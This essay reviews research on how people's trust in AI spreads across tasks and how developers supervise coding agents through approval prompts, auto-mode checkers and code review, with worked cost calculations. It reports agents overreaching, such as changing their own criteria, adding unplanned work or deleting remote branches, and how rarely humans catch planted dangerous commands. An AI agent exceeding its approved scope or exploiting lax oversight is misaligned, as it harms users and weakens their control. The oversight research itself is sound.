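Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how trust spreads between tasks with 32 people, most of them in their twenties. They used a household robot, which picked up objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked and dealt with traffic. For each machine, participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, so the similarity between tasks was based on their own judgment. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks, watched it either succeed at two tasks or fail at both, and rated the same three again. The failures were mild, such as the robot failing to grasp an object or the car stopping short of its parking space.

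Participants' trust ratings changed most for tasks of the type they had just watched, but they also changed for the other type. With the household robot, people's trust in a task of the same type ended up 0.28 points away from their trust in the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the can's shape was "similar to the bottle of soda".

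Trust gained from a success spread more to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people watched the car succeed at a task, their trust in it to do an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it to do the task they had watched. For a harder task, the difference was 2.43 points. The paper reports the same pattern for the household robot, but the averages printed in its text, 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, imply the opposite and are probably swapped. Distrust after a failure seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

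If a robot can follow a moving person, it is reasonable to think it can also reach a table. But people may judge how hard a task is for a system by how hard it would be for them. A person can deal with a notice of new bank details in a minute, so a user who has seen the assistant draft a good reply to a client might assume it can handle the notice too.

Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in each machine. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the machine on tasks like the ones they had just watched, and at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks of the other type. An email user who says they trust their assistant may therefore mostly mean that they trust it with the tasks they have seen it do, such as handling newsletters.

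The study measured what people said after two demonstrations, with nothing at stake. It does not show how far trust spreads after months of use, or whether people would have handed over the tasks they rated highly.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues model trust as a function that gives a level of trust for every possible task, including tasks the person has never seen the robot attempt. One version uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It works as follows:

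- Each task is a point in a space. The model finds the point from the words in the task's description, using lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings.
- A kernel, k, measures how similar two tasks are. It equals exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their points, so it is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for very different ones.
- Each task has a hidden score, and the person starts with a rough belief about it, described by an average m and a variance v.
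- After a success, Bayes' rule raises the score of that task. It also raises the scores of other tasks, by more where k is larger. A failure lowers them in the same way.
- The model converts the scores into trust between 0 and 1.

In simplified form, the last step is

trust = Φ(m / √(v + s²))

where s² represents chance variation in the robot's performance, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

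Suppose a new user of the email assistant starts with 50% trust in its handling of every message (m = 0, v = 1 and s² = 1). They then see it handle one routine message correctly. Bayes' rule puts their trust in its handling of another kind of message at

1/2 + arcsin(k/2) / π

with the angle in radians. A supplier's notice of new bank details that arrives with the monthly invoice looks a lot like routine mail, so k might be 0.8. For a lawyer's letter it might be 0.2. The same method gives the user's trust after longer runs of correctly handled routine mail:

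| Message | k | Trust after 1 success | After 10 | After 100 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another routine message | 1 | 67% | 92% | 99% | 99.5% |
| New bank details | 0.8 | 63% | 84% | 95% | 60% |
| Lawyer's letter | 0.2 | 53% | 59% | 64% | 60% |

After the assistant has handled 100 newsletters and receipts, this user thinks it will get the bank details wrong 5% of the time, but the real figure is 40%. Under the cost rule, they would value checking that message at an eighth of what it is worth. Their trust in the assistant with the lawyer's letter is about right, but only because they started at 50% and learned little from the newsletters.

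The user in this example updates their trust correctly, given how similar they think the messages are. Their mistake is judging similarity by appearance rather than by whether the assistant tends to fail on both.

The kernel alone can't explain why trust spreads more easily from hard tasks to easy ones, because it treats the similarity between two tasks as the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore started harder tasks with lower scores, which take more evidence to overcome. In one variant, they did this by giving the model a few imaginary successes and failures before the first demonstration.

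They tested that variant on people whose ratings it hadn't learned from. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.161 for the household robot and 0.176 for the car. A model with a single level of trust for all tasks had errors of 0.182 and 0.208. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the Gaussian process was no better than the single-trust model for the car, so similarity alone doesn't account for much of the improvement there.

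Word meanings are also a crude measure of similarity. In one test, the model took into account that the robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. It sensibly predicted that people would trust the robot more to go to a table (0.86) than to pick up a banana (0.61), but it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon". People wouldn't make that mistake, but they can make a milder version of it by trusting a system to handle a forged invoice because the invoice uses the same words as a real one.

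### Confident errors in a betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how distrust spreads, measuring trust through bets instead of ratings. Participants saw a simulated system answer 60 questions and state its confidence in each answer. Each time, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so participants had little besides the stated confidence to judge by.

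Normally the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, it got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. Bets dropped by about 1.4 cents and were still low over the last 20 questions, averaging 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such errors. The group also earned less after the errors, about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Correct answers with low stated confidence reduced bets less than confident errors did.

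In another version, the questions mixed trivia and maths, and the confident errors occurred in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents, a little over half as much, on the other, even though the screen showed which type each question was.

People could bet that an answer was right or wrong, so a lower bet means they were less sure of their own judgement, not necessarily that they trusted the answers less. Their judgement depended on the confidence figure, and a figure that is misleading for maths might also be misleading for trivia, so some spread is reasonable. How much is reasonable depends on whether the two types of question share a cause of error, which participants had no way of knowing.

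Distrust could also spread between parts of a single system. Suppose a pilot watches several gauges, each with its own automated aid, and one aid never fails while the others often do. A pilot who judged each aid on its own record would rely most on the one that never fails. But if trust spreads between similar tasks, the other aids' failures would lower the pilot's trust in that one too. The effect might be larger than in the betting game, because watching different gauges involves more similar tasks than trivia and maths.

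With the email assistant, trust and distrust could both spread at the same time. A botched reply to a client could make the user recheck newsletters that need no checking, while a long run of good newsletters could make them too relaxed about the bank details. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The betting game tested only how errors on one task affect trust in others, and every error was obvious as soon as the participant had placed a bet.

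### Whether users learn the error boundary

The spread of trust from one task to another would matter less if people soon learned where a system goes wrong. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether they do on Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

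All 58 participants had used the site before. They judged 80 videos with recommendations from a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time, and learned the correct answer after each of the first 40. For some participants, the assistant's errors were evenly divided between flowing and stalled vessels, while for the others, 90% of the errors were on one kind of vessel.

Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. Most people thought that it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, whether or not this was true:

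| What people said about the assistant's errors | Nine in ten on stalled vessels | Nine in ten on flowing vessels |
|---|---|---|
| More on stalled vessels | 4 | 1 |
| Equal | 11 | 10 |
| More on flowing vessels | 2 | 5 |

Of the 33 people who had a lopsided assistant and answered the question, only nine named the right kind of vessel. They had seen just ten errors with the correct answer shown, and they were busy judging the videos. But the pattern was very strong and depended on a single feature they had to consider every time.

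Volunteers could still catch errors without knowing the pattern. They rejected about 68% of the wrong recommendations when most of the errors were on flowing vessels, compared with 48% when most were on stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues attribute the difference to the volunteers being better at recognising flowing vessels, which made a false report of a stall easier to spot. The most accurate volunteers rejected about 80% of wrong recommendations and the least accurate about 36%.

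An email user may catch a misfiled invitation because they know what they wanted, even without knowing which messages the assistant tends to misfile. But they can catch only errors in messages they read, and to decide which messages to read, they need some idea of where the assistant tends to make mistakes.

### Boundaries that are easier to learn

People do learn some of the conditions under which a system makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues studied this with an online game in which a program called Marvin classifies objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Accepting a correct recommendation earns the player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The player can also ask for the right answer, which earns nothing. Defects are random, so players can't learn to recognise them and can earn money only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

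In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, but lost money on small blue ones. They then learned to overrule it on the blue ones too, made a mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. They made most of their mistakes before about round 45. Until then their rule was too narrow, as an email user's would be if they learned to check messages from one lawyer but not from other lawyers.

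Players earned more when a single rule, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two such rules. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Players learned less when Marvin's errors were harder to predict. When it made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, players improved over time, even if it got some of those objects right. But when it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, only about half of the players' choices were correct, and they hardly improved.

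The payoffs may explain part of this. If Marvin is never wrong outside the rule, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents each time. If it is wrong 15% of the time, accepting earns an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, with an occasional loss of 16 cents, so even a player who had learned the rule perfectly would have had little reason to accept. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which could make boundaries look easier to learn than they are.

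The game is much easier than supervising an email assistant. Players see a few simple features and learn immediately whether Marvin was right. The email assistant makes some errors in every region, and it makes about eight errors on rare mail in every 1,000 messages. Even a user who noticed all eight would have to work out what a supplier's notice and a lawyer's letter have in common.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to other patterns of error. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared how different patterns affect people who work with AI.

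### When an update moves the boundary

An update can make what a user has learned out of date. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the same game. Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and an update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised it to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For instance, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For other players, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

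Players did better after an update that introduced no new errors. When an update did introduce new errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they lost money while learning when the updated Marvin was wrong. The five-percentage-point improvement in accuracy didn't make up for those losses in the remaining rounds, though it might have in a longer game.

The same thing can happen with email. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, a user checks the 100 that are unusual or rare, catches 90% of the errors in them, and skips the routine mail. The assistant makes 20.5 errors and the user misses 6.1, of which 4.5 are in the routine mail. An update then raises accuracy on rare messages from 60% to 90% but lowers it on routine ones from 99.5% to 99%. The assistant now makes 19 errors, but the user misses 10 because nine are in mail they no longer read.

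Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose a way for developers to avoid some of these new errors. Training normally reduces a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They add a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old model got right

A larger λ increases the training penalty for errors the new model makes on cases the old one got right. In tests on predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, developers could avoid some of these new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding most of them reduced accuracy more.

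This method protects all of the old model's successes equally, but users are most exposed to new errors on tasks they have stopped checking. The stricter ideal is an update that stays correct wherever the old model was correct and the user trusted it. For the email user above, that means protecting the routine mail first. A developer with millions of users can't easily do this for each of them, since they trust the assistant with different things. Such an update also wouldn't help a user who wrongly trusts the assistant with bank details, because the old model already got many of those wrong.

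### Impressions that change when accuracy doesn't

To relearn a boundary, users first have to notice that the system has changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* that people can be poor at judging whether it has. In each of their three experiments, people reviewed output from a system that was always 80% accurate and estimated its accuracy after each of three rounds.

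| Task | People | Estimated accuracy over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in photos | 107 | Fell |
| Telling history from computer science textbooks | 144 | Rose |
| The same, with the order of the texts varied | 94 | Rose |

In the photo experiment, some people only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes the system had drawn around faces. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback also lowered trust, but trust ratings did not differ significantly in the expanded photo experiment. Telling people the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference either.

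Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the opposite trends. A box around something that isn't a face is clearly wrong, and people remember such errors. In the text experiments, people also judged which words best showed the topic of a passage, which is partly a matter of opinion, and they may have come to agree with the system's choices. But this explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the length of the rounds and the time each item took. The rise in the text experiments occurred even among people who weren't told that they were giving the system feedback, so feedback can't be the whole cause.

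The Stall Catchers volunteers also came to rate their assistant more highly, although its accuracy stayed at 75%. They rated its performance 2.45 out of 5 after the first 40 videos, when they were shown the correct answers, and 3.32 after the second 40, when they weren't. More practice with the assistant may have contributed, but people also had no way to confirm in the second set that a recommendation they had accepted was wrong. Email users rarely see the correct answer either, so they could come to think their assistant is improving when an update has made it worse.

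## How developers approve the actions of coding agents

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, but records from coding agents show how people supervise an intent predictor over months of their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using records up to early 2026.

With full auto-approval on, the agent carries out every action without asking the user. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

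### Less supervision or a different kind

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work without prior approval, watch it, and interrupt when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may instead supervise less and interrupt more for other reasons. Users who have switched off approval prompts cannot refuse a bad command beforehand, so they have to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more correction. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 6% of new users' turns and 15% of experienced users' turns, and every interruption catches an error. Experienced users would then catch 60% of errors, compared with 83% for new users, even though they interrupt 9% of turns rather than 5%.

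Developers seem to interrupt coding agents mostly to steer them. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the five most common reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, of whom 65% said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also offers little protection against a bad deletion, which can finish before anyone has read the command.

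People who reached 750 sessions were heavy users, and they may have auto-approved more from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people discovering the setting, because Claude Code asked for approval by default.

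Even if experienced users do supervise less, that could be reasonable, because under the cost rule fewer errors justify fewer checks. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work logged. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months of the study. The stable rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the group of users was changing and the analysis did not follow individuals as they gained experience. Developers objected far more often once the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in about 46% of their prompts.

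Developers can object often and still miss important errors. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code they kept as when they and the agent wrote it together. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that weaker supervision caused the difference.

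Neither set of records includes a count of the errors the agents made, and without one nobody can calculate a catch rate.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting a task. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

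An approval rate of 97% may be about right if most actions are safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99%. A user who refuses only one in seven dangerous commands will approve about 99.9%. The two rates are almost the same, although the second user approves most of the dangerous commands.

The figure also leaves out actions for which users no longer see a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. If those actions counted as approvals, the rate would be even higher. But the remaining prompts are probably for less routine commands, which users are likely to refuse more often.

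Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers often revised a plan several times, with the agent's help, before letting the work begin. In that setting, a developer can reject a plan to get another draft without having found a mistake in it.

A plan also gives the user more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes contain much more information. The extra information could explain why people reject plans more often, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of the other differences.

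Reading a plan carefully helps only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. But in the 102 Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers described agents that changed their own criteria or added work outside the plan. Even an agent that follows its plan can use a harmful command to carry out a step that looked harmless. For example, a user might approve a plan that includes "clean up old branches" without expecting the agent to delete them from the remote server.

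### A planted dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's checker.

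The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the checker 89%. The published counts also show how far their successes overlapped:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. The second figure rests on six commands, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding human review to the checker would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A second reviewer adds little when the cases the first one misses are also the hardest for the second.

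These testers may have been less careful than people are at their own computers. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed. Under the cost rule, they had no reason to read the prompts, except that the vendor might think badly of them. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, but perhaps only with the coding task. The result is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so in their own projects.

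The checker's 89% catch rate also has limits, because it was measured on clearly dangerous commands. The real unauthorised actions in Anthropic's March test were sometimes ambiguous, and the checker missed 17% of them. Comparing catch rates also ignores false alarms, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

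Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with research on rare targets, but tiredness could also explain it. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than from time spent working.

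### When unwanted actions are common

People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and an automated reviewer decided for a second group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

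Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. The automated reviewer blocked about 54%, and the group with rules about 40%. Seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, which constantly reminded Yan's participants to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. This rarity may explain part of the gap between 60% in Yan's experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's. The experiments also used different people, tasks and kinds of bad action, so they can't show how much of the gap rarity explains.

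Participants in the group with rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, they explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them up took time, and the total time spent on permissions was not reliably lower.

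These results matter beyond programming. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, and many users of those apps aren't developers.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and whose account owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

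These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. People who worked on live databases might have preferred manual approval, and mistakes there would be more serious in either mode.

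Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. Its figures may still be right, and it did publish the checker's 17% miss rate, but it chose the tests and the comparisons. Outsiders could repeat the experiment with hired testers, but only Anthropic can draw a random sample of all its sessions.

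Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. This may seem odd for a company whose testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the cost rule supports it. Suppose that 1% of such changes are dangerous, the checker misses 11% of those, and each miss costs 100 hours. A reviewer who catches only 5.2% of what the checker misses saves an average of

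0.01 × 0.11 × 0.052 × 360,000 seconds = 20.6 seconds

per change, so a ten-second look is worth making. If a miss costs only one hour, the saving is 0.2 seconds. Someone who reviews a few changes a week and knows they are important may also catch far more than a tester on their fiftieth prompt.

### What makes developers look more closely

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% when it was unexpected. Some were also more careful at work than on personal projects.

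It makes sense for developers to watch for actions that could do damage, but whether an action is unexpected is a less reliable guide. An agent can go too far while doing roughly what the user asked, and that may not surprise anyone. Many of the checker's misses in March were of this kind.

Familiarity made some people less careful. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice or admit that they have become less careful. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they would read nothing and only test the result.

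The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often reviewed their agents' code more carefully than their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, and the difference was not significant. An approved command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code later may not reveal the damage.

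Of the developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for sensitive files without close review. It isn't clear whether this habit made them more careful or they were already careful.

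If developers followed the cost rule, the autonomy they gave an agent should depend heavily on the task. In this survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Activities are coarse categories, since testing a toy project and testing a payment system count as the same activity. Still, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

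Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues accepted an agent's work in unfamiliar programming languages or libraries because they couldn't judge it. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". The cost rule can justify accepting such work, but that doesn't make errors in it less likely. These few cases from interviews don't show how common the habit is.

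The studies disagree about how much developers watch agents at work. Dhanorkar's interviewees rarely watched and instead relied on plans, test results and a quick look at the output. But 57% of the developers in Wu's survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, about a year before the survey, and the interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks. People may also mean different things by "watching". Park and colleagues saw developers alternate between following the agent and leaving it alone, and one developer said they used the time to do other work or watch YouTube.

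### Reviewing an agent's code over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers as they gained experience, though they were reviewing code after an agent had written it instead of answering permission prompts. It analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

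Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. This argument is weak because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Reviewers can also rationally inspect code less closely when errors become rarer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code and that the agents received updates during 2025.

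Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is some evidence that the rise did not come from a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers could also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would lead to better code. To separate habit from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed early and late in the period.

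### Explanations still to be tested

Several of the explanations in these studies are hypotheses, and some of the researchers label them that way:

| Hypothesis | Proposed by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rarely watch agents because they give them small, quick tasks | Dhanorkar and colleagues | Interviews with 17 developers |
| Developers who watch and interrupt agents look less closely at permission requests | Wu and colleagues | No direct test |
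| Developers look less closely as requests accumulate in a session | Wu and colleagues | Fits the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers |
| Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand | Wu and colleagues | A weak correlation, which could run the other way |
| Reviewers approve more of an agent's code out of habit | Yu and colleagues | More approvals and fewer comments, which better code could also explain |

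The second hypothesis is the most relevant to Anthropic's February data. If it is true, people replace one form of supervision with another, but the new form might catch fewer errors. Researchers could test this directly by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of experienced users who auto-approve and of users who approve each action, then comparing how many each group stops in time. If the users who auto-approve stopped fewer, the move to auto-approval would have reduced protection, however often they interrupted for other reasons.

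## Whether a more accurate predictor can cause more harm

A more accurate predictor makes fewer errors, but more of those errors may go unnoticed if its users check it less. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, worried that generative AI is so nearly accurate that people "lose their sense of suspicion over time" and end up trusting it with everything.

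The argument has four premises:

1. Accuracy improves mainly on common tasks.
2. Users check a more accurate system less.
3. They check it less on rare tasks too, although its accuracy there has hardly changed.
4. An uncaught error costs more on a rare task than on a common one.

If all four are true, total harm can rise while overall accuracy improves. It doesn't have to, because the errors avoided on common tasks might outweigh the extra errors missed on rare tasks.

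### The argument in numbers

The harm from each region is

errors × (1 − catch rate) × cost of an uncaught error

Suppose the email assistant replaced an older version that was right about 90% of routine messages instead of 99.5%, and equally accurate on the rest. Users caught 80% of the old version's errors and catch 20% of the new one's. An uncaught error costs 50 units on a rare message and 1 unit on any other. For 1,000 messages, the harm is:

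| Region | Old errors | Harm, 80% caught | New errors | Harm, 20% caught everywhere | Harm, 20% caught on routine mail, 80% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 18 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Unusual | 8 | 1.6 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Rare | 8 | 80 | 8 | 320 | 80 |
| All | 106 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 330 | 85.2 |

Overall accuracy rises from 89.4% to 97.95%, but harm more than triples. The time users save by checking less doesn't make up for this. If a unit of harm is an hour of wasted time, the extra harm is 230 hours, while checking all 1,000 messages for ten seconds each would take less than three hours.

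But if users relax only on routine mail, harm falls to 85.2, less than with the old version. The conclusion that the new assistant is worse therefore depends on the assumption that people also relax on rare tasks.

Even a small drop in the catch rate can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Better accuracy on routine mail can save at most 18 units of harm, because routine errors caused only 18. Each percentage point off the catch rate on rare messages adds 4 units. If the catch rate on unusual and rare messages falls from 80% to below about 76.5%, the new assistant does more harm than the old one. The drop from 80% to 20% in the example is invented, and far steeper than this result requires.

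Harm would still rise under much weaker assumptions about accuracy and how harmful each error is. If people catch 20% of errors on every kind of message, harm rises as long as an error on a rare message is more than twice as harmful as any other error. Accuracy on rare messages would have to improve from 60% to about 89% to bring harm back to 99.6 units.

### Whether people relax on rare tasks too

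Experiments on how trust spreads between tasks give some reason to expect that people check a system less on one task when it does well on another, but most of these experiments measured ratings or bets, not how much people checked.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people check the work of coding agents. Some of the agents' defects were silent, meaning that nothing visibly went wrong. People found these more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent got something right in between. The agent's most recent results affected how well people checked its work, whatever the next task was.

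If email users behave the same way, better accuracy on routine mail would remove some of the errors that keep them alert. With the old assistant, about one message in nine contains an error, so a rare message will fairly often arrive just after an error. The error rate falls to about one message in 49 with the new assistant.

Participants also checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, and when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. Low stakes justify less checking under the cost rule, but unfamiliar code is a more worrying reason to check less, because the agent may also be less reliable on unfamiliar work. Professionals may not realise that a task is beyond them. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) argues that work from a neighbouring field often still seems understandable, so a prompt to think harder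 may not help.

However, good performance on ordinary roads doesn't always lead drivers to trust automation everywhere. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's partial driving automation. They often switched it off when they expected it to fail or thought it couldn't handle conditions such as bad weather or poorly marked roads. Expected failure came up 138 times in the interviews and weather 75 times.

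Most of the drivers interviewed were men, many were engineers, and Nordhoff recruited them through online communities for enthusiasts, so they probably knew more about the system's limits than most drivers do. Some also said the car had switched the automation off because they had stopped paying attention. Still, the interviews suggest that people can supervise a system more closely in some regions than in others if they can recognise the regions in advance. A driver can see snow or a junction coming, but a supplier's notice of new bank details may look like any other invoice.

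### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an older version of this argument about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. This takes away the easy parts of the operator's job and makes the hard parts harder.

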